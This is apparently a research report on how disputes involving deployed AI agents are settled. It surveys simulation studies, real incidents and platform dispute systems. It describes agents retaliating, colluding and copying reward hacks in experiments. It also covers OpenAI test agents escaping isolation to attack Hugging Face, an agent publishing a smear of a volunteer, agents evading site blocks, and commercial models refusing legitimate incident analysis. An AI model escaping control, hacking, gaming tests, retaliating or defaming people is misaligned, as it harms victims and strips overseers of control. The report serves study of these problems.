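| Akkil and colleagues | Four, including Grok and Claude | Live and thrive in an assigned role | Violence, theft and arson, usually by a known attacker | 15 days | Frequent retaliation in the all-Grok town, none recorded in the all-Claude town, and one Claude agent that struck back in the mixed town |
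| Teo | Small Qwen models | Choose a contribution | Anonymous fines | 10 rounds | Almost no retaliation |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Nine, ordinary and reasoning | No stated goal | Fines or rewards, with identities reshuffled every round | 15 rounds | More rewards than punishments |

Differences in the available actions are probably the main reason Teo's agents did not retaliate and the Grok agents did. Anchor knew who had punched it and could punch back immediately. Time also matters, because Kade put up with repeated arson before striking back on the tenth day, and a ten-round game may end before an agent retaliates.

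Some of the towns' prompts encouraged conflict. Anchor's role was to "manufacture productive conflict", and Blackbox's included taking what it could. All agents learned that punching someone could increase their influence, although it was a crime. But the agents in the all-Claude town had the same prompts and did not fight, so the model also affected whether agents fought.

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, split a simulated town of 25 agents into two groups and repeatedly told some agents in their prompts that the other group threatened their safety and resources. Those agents committed more hostile acts. Friendly contact between the groups, which the researchers had not planned, reduced later hostility. A deployer that tells its agent to treat every competitor as a threat might provoke similar hostility.

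More capable models will not necessarily show more restraint. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reports sophisticated reasoning by leading models in simulated nuclear crises, but an agent can use such reasoning to win a confrontation as well as to avoid one. No court can settle a nuclear crisis, so these simulations are also a poor test of whether an agent would file a complaint over an $80 dispute.

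### Rules, penalties and the agents' own choices

A written rule may do little without enforcement. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that ran competing companies and could collude by dividing markets between them. The experiment compared no rules, a ban on collusion in the prompt, and a "governance graph", which is a public set of rules with escalating penalties. A program monitored the market and applied the penalties. Agents colluded less under the governance graph than under the ban or with no rules. Ng and Shen adapted this design for the central governance in their market.

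The result is good evidence for automatic penalties when a program can detect the offence, for example from sales figures that show a divided market.

Agents that write their own rules may also favour a central enforcer. In 30 separate runs in *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules their group should have. They often proposed penalties, but always wanted the system or an overseer to impose them. They never proposed that agents pay to punish one another, though rules that evolved without such discussion did include this. The preference may be weak, since the agents did not have to pay for the overseer.

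Agents may also support a rule in principle but reject it when it would hurt them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) had five agents manage a shared fishery and write their own laws, including penalties and exile. As fish ran short, the agents wrote laws that would have saved the group and then voted them down. A single sentence in the prompt could change how willing they were to exile a member. Agents' votes are therefore weak evidence that a forum is legitimate, particularly if their deployers can change the result by editing a prompt.

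### When a rejected cheat spreads

Agents can learn how to cheat from a public ruling against a cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six commercial models. The agents wrote code that had to pass several tests. One test was faulty, so a correct program would fail it, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Agents could see a record of their teammates' earlier work.

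When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record copied it.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better, provided they came before a cheat had been accepted. In one test, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only exception among the six models, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

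The rejections carried no fine or suspension, so the experiments tested rulings without enforcement. The experiments also gave agents a strong reason to cheat, since honest code could not pass. A marketplace that publishes its rulings should leave out the details of how a cheat worked until it has closed the loophole, and should reverse mistaken approvals quickly. Vaid found that a note saying an earlier approval had been reversed cut copying only from 96% to 68%.

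### What is missing without deployers, money and liability

As in the experiments with people, the record usually showed who had cheated, so nobody had to establish the facts. Offenders also could not return under new names.

The experiments barely penalize mistakes. An agent in Ng and Shen's market lost 1 point for fining an innocent trader, whereas a real retailer that disabled an innocent company's agent could owe $1,500 and face a criminal charge. Fear of liability might make real agents retaliate less than simulated ones. But real losses might lead deployers to demand a tougher response, and we can't determine from the experiments which effect would be stronger.

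The simulations also left out the people who would normally step in. After Flora's first fire, Kade's deployer could have complained to Flora's deployer, moved Kade elsewhere or called the police. Flora's deployer might have shut Flora down to avoid a lawsuit. Kade had nobody to call, so its theft shows what an agent may do when left alone for days, a situation a careful company would try to prevent.

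A marketplace that wants to know whether a complaint system will work needs to test it with the agents that will use it, under the instructions their deployers give them, rather than ask a model what those agents would do. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared models with the results of 30 classic experiments on people. The best model scored 0.847 at predicting the direction of an effect, but only 0.453 when simulated participants had to reproduce the effect through their own actions.

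## What happened when deployed agents caused harm

Real incidents involve the deployers, money and legal liability that the experiments left out. Enough public evidence exists to trace four recent disputes from the harm to the response.

| Dispute | Injured party's first response | Who established the facts | Who has ruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Shut the agents out and reported the attack | Both companies, then outside researchers | Nobody yet, but California has sued |
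| Cathedral's agents entered Anthropic's business systems | Confirmed a limited intrusion and disputed its seriousness | The two companies, which disagree | Nobody |
| Perplexity's agent shopped on Amazon | Blocked the agent | Amazon, then a judge on early evidence | A federal judge, provisionally |
| A coding agent attacked a volunteer's reputation | Published his own account | The volunteer and the agent's anonymous operator | Nobody |

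### How Hugging Face responded to the break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, but some tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

Agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, counted about 1,200 agents on their main message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to look for clues about how the test was scored. Most already had the hidden data and could have passed by submitting it, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they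 had obtained it.

Hugging Face's response was purely defensive. On 13 July it locked the agents out and asked Modal, a cloud provider, to remove them from a customer's program that they were using as a base. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that it fixed the flaws, replaced stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines, hired outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement. It also had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safety filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, so it used a model that it could run on its own computers.

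The lockout only partly explains why the attack ended. METR found that many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine.

Retaliating could have harmed other victims, because the agents had been working through the Modal customer's program and storing files in someone else's account on another service. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it still did not know whose agents were responsible.

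### How the two companies identified the attacker

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found OpenAI's server name and the storage account that the agents had used. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

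Attribution therefore took a week from the lockout and relied on records from both companies. It could have come sooner, since some OpenAI staff had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, OpenAI's security responders traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test, but advised that there was no need to stop it. Hugging Face could have waited much longer for an answer if the deployer had kept poor records or preferred to stay quiet.

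Hugging Face then asked OpenAI directly for a remedy. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI executives and requested several measures, including $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences. He also wanted OpenAI to release the details of the attack. At that point Hugging Face had disclosed more than OpenAI. It had published a 23-page account by late July, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

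No neutral body had assessed the damage, so there was no independent figure to compare with the $100 million. Hugging Face had a strong bargaining position because the incident was famous and OpenAI wanted to show it was taking responsibility. A small company with the same losses might not have gotten a meeting.

### METR's investigation

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They published their findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

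OpenAI set much of the scope. METR agreed to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour, which did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how much damage the agents did. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that the removals did not affect its conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges being aware, while drafting, that companies might stop inviting outside investigators.

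The researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. METR found that the researchers' agents made errors and tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and it could not rule out that they had lied.

Even so, the report is far more informative than either company's first statement, and it includes findings that embarrass OpenAI. It is good evidence of what the agents did and why, but it could not settle who was at fault. Deployers can also decline to invite an investigator, so this kind of investigation is a poor basis for resolving disputes with less cooperative ones.

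### California's lawsuit

State governments acted without being asked. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in early August, telling it to keep all evidence related to the break-in. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena. California served its own subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, four months after the attack.

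California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state argues the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and notified the affected organisations, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

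California wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices. It also seeks repayment of improperly obtained money, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count violations very differently, but at that total, the court-ordered changes would matter much more to OpenAI than the penalties.

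Hugging Face is not a party to the case. A win for California could make future attacks less likely without deciding whether OpenAI owes Hugging Face $100 million or anything else.

A criminal case would face a different obstacle, which is proving knowledge. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who points out that hacking is a crime only if done knowingly. Some of the agents wrote that the attack was unauthorised, but a prosecutor would have to prove what OpenAI's people knew.

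### The European Commission's inquiries

By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic had also disclosed that its agents had got out of test environments. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

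Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is a much stronger threat than California's penalties. But some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, an exemption that could cover models a company is only testing. If they are right, the law would not apply at the stage of development when these agents escaped.

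### Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. It said they had reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations.

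The companies agreed that the agents had got in but disagreed on whether Cathedral had behaved properly. Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards of security research. Each company appealed to the rules that favoured it, and no court or arbitrator decided which applied.

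A company that invites outsiders to test its systems can reduce this uncertainty by stating what the testers may enter, when they must stop and who will settle disagreements. But these terms would not bind a tester who never accepted them, and the customers whose details Cathedral's agents accessed had no say in them.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon objected to the agent using customers' accounts and blocked it in August 2025. Within a day, according to Amazon, Perplexity released an update that got around the block. Amazon also complained that the agent presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, which made it hard to distinguish from a human customer.

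Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and California hacking laws. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should be able to go wherever the customer can. Amazon replied that a customer's permission is not enough if the website's owner has refused. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month.

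The first court ruling came about seven months after Amazon's block and took effect only briefly, if at all. But going to court turned a technical contest into a legal question that other websites also need answered. Amazon was able to wait and pay lawyers, while a small shop that failed to block the same agent would probably have had to put up with it.

Amazon also had a commercial reason to keep the agent out, because it sells ads shown to people who browse its site and offers its own shopping assistant. A technical block would have let Amazon decide alone whether customers could use a competitor's agent. The lawsuit at least lets Perplexity argue that they should be allowed to.

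### An agent attacks a volunteer's reputation

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, rejected the code because the project required a person to take responsibility for contributions. The agent then looked up his past work and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity.

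Shambaugh answered on the project's website and published his own account. The agent posted an apology, but the original accusation had already spread. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then published and retracted an article about the dispute that included quotations an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh.

The agent's anonymous operator came forward about a week later and denied having ordered the attack or read the post before it appeared. The operator also released the agent's instructions, which were to have strong opinions and not to back down if it was right. If the operator's account is true, the agent chose its own target and method, though the operator had encouraged it to be combative. Nobody could easily check this account, because the operator controlled the records and stayed anonymous.

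Anonymity also made a defamation claim impractical. Shambaugh could refute the agent in public because he understood the technology and had a sympathetic audience. A person without those advantages might have found out about the post only when an employer searched for their name.

### Websites and AI crawlers

Website owners use self-help against AI companies every day. Crawlers are programs that collect web pages, often to train AI models or answer users' questions. A website can publish a file asking them to stay away, but nothing in the file forces them to obey. Many websites therefore use stronger measures:

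- **Blocking.** In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.
- **Charging.** Cloudflare also started testing a system that lets a website demand payment for each page a crawler collects.
- **Decoy pages.** Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, introduced in March 2025, leads disobedient crawlers through AI-generated pages that human visitors are not meant to see.
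- **Computing puzzles.** A program called Anubis makes a visitor's browser do a small calculation before it can open a page. This costs one reader very little but is meant to be expensive for a crawler that wants millions of pages.

Most of these measures only shield the website, but decoys can also harm the crawler's operator. Cloudflare fills its decoy pages with accurate but irrelevant facts, whereas a program called Nepenthes feeds crawlers endless nonsense that could damage a model trained on it. This makes Nepenthes closer to a countermeasure. A website that used it could also harm a research project or archive if it mistook their crawler for an AI company's.

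Crawlers have adapted to these defences. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler as an ordinary browser and switching network addresses after websites blocked it. Cloudflare had set up new websites that barred all crawlers, then found that Perplexity could answer questions about their contents. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for its own. The same month Codeberg, a site that hosts software projects, reported that crawlers could now solve Anubis's puzzles.

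The arms race between website owners and crawler operators has mostly raised costs rather than led either side to attack the other's systems. It also affects innocent visitors, who get slower pages and are sometimes blocked by mistake. The conflict has probably stayed limited because crawler operators want data, not revenge, and website owners have cheap defences.

### What publicised cases leave out

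Disputes become public when the victim is prominent, the story is unusual or a government sues. Two companies that quietly agree on a refund leave no public record, nor does a victim who never discovers the harm. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all major AI companies.

A handful of publicised cases can show that something is possible, such as hundreds of agents joining an attack that nobody ordered, and can give rough timings. Hugging Face shut its attackers out within about two and a half days and identified them a week later, but the first lawsuit by a state over the attack took four months. These cases cannot show how often agents cause harm or whether self-help works better than going to court.

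These cases also overrepresent large technology companies. Hugging Face could analyse an intrusion with its own AI system, and Amazon could pursue a long lawsuit, but the retailer with an $80 complaint could do neither.

### Have agents retaliated against other agents?

None of these cases clearly shows one deployed agent retaliating against another without human direction. People at Amazon decided to block Perplexity's agent, and people at Perplexity decided to evade the block. People also configured the defences against crawlers. The agent that criticised Shambaugh may have acted on its own, but it attacked a person rather than another agent.

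The agents that attacked Hugging Face had conflicts with one another. They developed rules for shared work, under which an agent could announce a "hold" to make others wait or a "veto" to stop a plan. METR found that agents often followed these rules but sometimes ignored them. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead. Another discovered that somebody had overwritten its files despite its hold. It decided to restore them and post a veto, and did not mention punishing the culprit.

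On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another agent and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began signing messages with cryptographic keys, and at least 19 of them published keys that day. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same agent, but only if others checked them, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking its signature.

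OpenAI also reports that some agents took "destructive actions to stop the transfer of private data". This would be a countermeasure by agents against agents, taken without human direction and meant to protect an outsider rather than to take revenge. The message OpenAI quotes as an example shows only an agent refusing to take part.

Larger numbers of agents argue on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. A study of conflict there found a low overall rate, but one hostile comment in a thread tended to lead to more. This could be verbal retaliation, or it could mean that some topics provoke everyone or that agents built on the same model imitate the tone of what they just read. People can also tell their agents what to post, so a hostile exchange may reflect a quarrel between the agents' owners.

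Retaliation between deployed agents could also go unrecognized. A company can see that a flood of requests is slowing its service, but usually only the other deployer can see whether its agent sent them by mistake, to finish its work faster, or in retaliation for an earlier block.

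## How platforms and exchanges judge automated disputes

Few of the recent disputes over deployed agents have produced a ruling, but other automated disputes get one every day. Stock exchanges cancel trades between computers, card companies reverse payments, and YouTube processed 2.5 billion copyright claims in 2025.

### Cancelling trades on a stock exchange

Trading programs can sell shares at an absurd price before any person notices, so US exchanges have rules for cancelling "clearly erroneous" trades. Either trader can ask for a review, normally within 30 minutes of the trade. Exchange staff compare the price with a reference price, usually the price of the last trade before the trouble began, and cancel the trade if the gap is too wide. They usually decide within another 30 minutes, and can also act without a request.

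The largest test came on 6 May 2010, in the flash crash. Share indexes fell more than 5% in five minutes from 2:40 p.m. and recovered almost completely in the next 90 seconds, according to *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, a speech by the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (Schapiro, 2010). Many trading programs had withdrawn from the market. For some shares, the only offers left were stub quotes, prices as low as a cent that dealers had posted to meet a formal duty to quote. The dealers never expected to trade at these prices, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds.

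After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last price at 2:40. They cancelled 20,761 trades in more than 300 securities, compared with about 118 a day in the preceding weeks. The cancelled trades were still less than 0.3% of all trades made in those 20 minutes.

For a share worth $40 at 2:40, the cutoff for cancelling a sale was $16. An investor who sold at $15 got the share back, while the sale stood for one who sold at $17 and lost $23. Many individual investors had placed stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a share once it falls below a set price. Schapiro, the SEC's head, estimated that the crash triggered more than $2 billion of these orders. If each sold at 10% below the day's closing price, the investors lost over $200 million, and a 60% threshold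 would not have helped them. A year later she told Marketplace (2011) that many more investors had sold at unreasonably low prices and not had their trades cancelled. Some buyers also lost money because they had already resold shares from cancelled trades and had to replace them at the recovered price.

The main complaint was that the exchanges chose the threshold after seeing the damage. For ordinary errors they typically used 10% to 20%. The SEC approved clearer rules that September and got rid of stub quotes in November, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC’s Schapiro* (2011). The new threshold for an event affecting 20 or more stocks was 30%, which would have covered the investor who sold at $17.

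Exchanges also began pausing trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. A pause does not require anyone to decide who is right, so it can take effect as quickly as the programs trade. A data marketplace could similarly suspend an agent's sales when complaints about the agent suddenly rise, then look for the cause.

### Copyright claims on YouTube

Content ID is YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material. Rightsholders supply copies of their work, and software compares new videos with them. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* and Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report* explain how a dispute proceeds:

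1. The software finds a match and makes a claim. Depending on the rightsholder's instructions, YouTube may block the video or give the rightsholder its advertising revenue.
2. The uploader can dispute the claim. The rightsholder then has 30 days to uphold or release it, and it expires if there is no answer.
3. If the rightsholder upholds the claim, the uploader can appeal. The rightsholder must then give up or send a formal takedown notice under US copyright law.
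4. The uploader can contest the notice. YouTube then restores the video unless the rightsholder files a lawsuit.

*YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* (Van der Sar, 2026) reports that the number of claims rose 14% that year. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed only 0.54% of automated claims and 1.13% of manual ones in 2024. At the automated rate, 2.2 billion claims would produce about 12 million disputes. More than 65% of disputes ended in the uploader's favour, usually because the rightsholder released the claim or missed the deadline. Only 10,698 claims reached the fourth step in 2025, or about one in 230,000, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

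A low dispute rate does not mean that the claims are accurate, because many uploaders may not know their rights, may fear a penalty, or may have too little revenue at stake to bother. Uploaders who do object probably have better cases than those who don't, so it doesn't follow that 65% of all claims are wrong.

The main complaint about YouTube's dispute process is that the rightsholder is the first judge of its own claim, while YouTube mostly sets deadlines and carries out the result. In medieval Iceland, by contrast, a court decided and the winner had to enforce the verdict. Plagiarism Today also doubts that the uploader has really won when a claim expires after 30 days. By then, a video about the news may have lost most of its audience. YouTube can protect advertising revenue better than it can protect the audience, because it holds the revenue until the dispute ends if the uploader disputes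 the claim within five days.

### Reversing card payments

A chargeback returns a card payment to the buyer. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card, and often has up to 120 days after the purchase to do so. The bank chooses a reason code, such as fraud or goods not as described, and takes the money back through the merchant's bank. The merchant can accept the loss or send evidence. If the two banks still disagree, a card network such as Visa or Mastercard can make a final ruling. A dispute that goes that far can take months.

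Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk* cites a Mastercard report that expects chargebacks to grow 24% between 2025 and 2028, to 324 million a year. Merchants have long complained that some customers dispute purchases they actually made, leaving the merchant to prove its case or pay.

If the retailer had bought its $400 data set by card, it could have told its bank that the data was not as described. A purchase an agent makes by mistake is harder to classify. TinyFish's *Who Pays to Unwind It* points out that no existing reason code covers an agent that misunderstood its user. If an agent orders the wrong couch, the user still authorised the agent, and the merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

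The card companies have given different answers:

- **Visa.** Its October 2026 rules make cardholders responsible for what a registered agent provider does, but contain no special procedure for disputes over agents, according to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability*.
- **American Express.** It has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, as The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports. Chargeflow adds that this protects cardholders but leaves the merchant's position unstated.
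- **Mastercard.** Mastercard issues digital tokens that tie each agent to one user. These can help show whose agent paid, but not what the user asked it to buy.

Under the ordinary rules, the merchant pays unless it wins the dispute or the payment used a secure method that moves fraud losses to the cardholder's bank. No rule makes the company that supplied the agent pay. Chargeflow also notes that disputes over agents count towards the ratios that Visa and Mastercard use to monitor merchants. Chargeflow and Chargebacks911 both sell help with chargebacks, so they have a reason to emphasise the missing procedure, but it is a real problem for merchants.

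Buyers who pay through x402 have no bank that can reverse the payment, so they lack the main protection that payment cards offer. Visa, Mastercard and American Express support the standard anyway. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) reports that all three are members of the foundation that has governed it since July 2026. Coinbase counted more than 160 million payments by agents on its Base network in June.

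### Outside review of platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision before an independent body certified by a national regulator. Users can object when a platform removes their post, suspends their account or leaves up a post they reported. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven such bodies, all free to users. The platform pays whether it wins or loses.

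Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the centre handles disputes. A user fills in a form, and staff check that the complaint falls within the centre's remit. They then ask the platform for the disputed content. If the platform sends it, reviewers decide whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. If the platform does not send it within 30 days, the centre can rule for the user by default. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to follow the centre's decision.

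The centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, of which about half were eligible. It took an average of 65 days to decide a case and overturned 59% of the platform decisions it could review. However, 72% of its rulings were default decisions, made because the platform had not supplied the content. A default decision does not show that the platform made a mistake, and the user may gain nothing from it. The problem was worst for suspended accounts, where the centre had more than 5,000 eligible disputes but reviewed fewer than 150.

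Platforms give various reasons for withholding content. In 2025 YouTube objected that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube has since begun to send some content.

Compliance also depends heavily on the platform. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, a Berlin dispute settlement body where Eder and Russo work. TikTok acted in line with the body's conclusions in almost 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did in about 13%.

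Platforms and their allies object instead to free complaints, which Sullivan and colleagues, drawing on work with an industry partnership, argue encourage quantity over quality. The EU based its first proposal on a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which outside review made a platform's decisions more accurate. There, users paid a fee that they recovered only if they won, the platform paid the reviewer only if it lost, and rulings were binding. The final law made fees optional. It also made rulings non-binding, partly for fear of privatising the courts. Users choose which body hears their case, so competition between the bodies drove fees to zero. Hungary's body, which had charged about €10, dropped its fee in March 2026.

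Competition for users may also tempt a dispute settlement body to rule in their favour, but a fee would deter people with good cases as well as bad ones. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, treats fees, information sharing and compliance as separate problems. This seems right, since charging users €10 would not make Meta carry out more rulings.

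Many more disputes go through platforms' internal appeals. The European Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions this way and that platforms reversed about 50 million of them, or 30%. But these appeals can be hard to use. On 30 November the Commission bound Meta to its promises to simplify its reporting and complaint tools. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20.

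### Trading bots without a referee

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of cryptocurrency transactions that no single company runs. Some traders use bots there to profit from other people's pending orders. In a "sandwich" trade, a bot detects a pending buy order for a token, buys some first, and sells after the order has pushed up the price. The other trader pays more, and the bot's owner keeps the difference.

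In April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno turned this strategy against the bots. According to prosecutors, they spent months preparing to lure the bots into trades. They then exploited a flaw in MEV-Boost, software used by most of the computers that add transactions to the blockchain, and made about $25 million in 12 seconds. Fixing the flaw could protect other traders, but nobody had the authority to cancel the trades.

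Federal prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*. The defence argued in a *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss the Indictment* (2024) that the supposed victims had programmed their own bots to make sandwich trades. Unchained's *Mistrial Declared After MEV Brothers Accused of $25 Million Exploit* reports that prosecutors called the scheme a "bait and switch" at trial, while the defence compared it to stealing a base in baseball.

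Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports that the jury could not agree after a three-week trial and three days of deliberation, and that Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025. The lawyers had argued over whether the brothers could be guilty if they did not know their actions were illegal. DL News reports that some jurors cried under the strain.

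On 16 November 2026 Clarke acquitted both men. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* explains that prosecutors had not shown that the brothers made any material misrepresentation. Clarke added that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct", but did not decide whether the brothers had behaved properly or broken some other law. A 1977 Supreme Court decision generally prevents prosecutors from appealing this kind of acquittal, though the bots' owners could still try to sue.

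The criminal case ended more than three and a half years after the trades and recovered nothing for the bots' owners. Clarke's court had to decide whether a sequence of automated transactions amounted to a lie, whereas the exchanges in 2010 only had to compare prices. A marketplace for agents can avoid some of this difficulty by stating in advance which tactics it forbids and which trades it will undo.

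### Why a platform's rulings take effect

These systems differ in who decides a dispute and who controls what the parties are fighting over.

| System | Who decides first | Who controls the money or access | How a decision takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock exchange | Exchange staff | The exchange and the firms that settle its trades | They delete the trade |
| Content ID | The rightsholder | YouTube | YouTube blocks or restores the video, or redirects its revenue |
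| Payment card | The cardholder's bank | The banks | They take the money back from the merchant |
| EU dispute body | The independent body | The platform | The platform chooses whether to comply |
| Ethereum | Nobody | The owner of each account | There is no decision to carry out |

A delay between a trade and its payment makes enforcement easier. In 2010 shares and money changed hands three business days after a trade, so the exchanges could cancel a trade before anyone had paid. Card networks can recover money later because the merchant's bank remains part of the system and can deduct the sum from the merchant's future sales.

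A platform also has most of the evidence. An exchange records every trade, and YouTube has both the video and the copy it resembles. The EU bodies have to ask the platform for the content, which is why so many of their cases end by default.

Having evidence that fits the question matters as much as deciding quickly. An exchange needs to know how far a price moved, and its records show that. Content ID can detect a copied song, but copyright law may still allow the copying, for example in a review. The retailer's complaint is closer to the copyright problem, because the marketplace's records alone cannot settle it.

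### The platform as an interested judge

A platform that controls the money usually has a stake in the outcome. An exchange earns fees from the traders whose deals it may cancel. YouTube shares advertising revenue with rightsholders, so both can profit when a claimed video stays up. In 2024, rightsholders chose to collect money from videos rather than block them in more than 90% of claims. These interests don't prove that a particular decision was biased, but they give the losing side reason to wonder whether it was.

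Platforms also write most of the rules they apply. The European Commission reports that 99% of content decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms rather than removing content reported as illegal. A marketplace that sold its own data could ban "misleading" data sets, decide what counts as misleading and then enforce the ban against its competitors.

Appeals do little to correct this. An exchange can rule out appeals when it has cancelled so many trades that the market needs a final answer at once. An uploader who loses at YouTube may face a lawsuit costing far more than the video earns. A trader that sues its main marketplace also risks offending the company it depends on.

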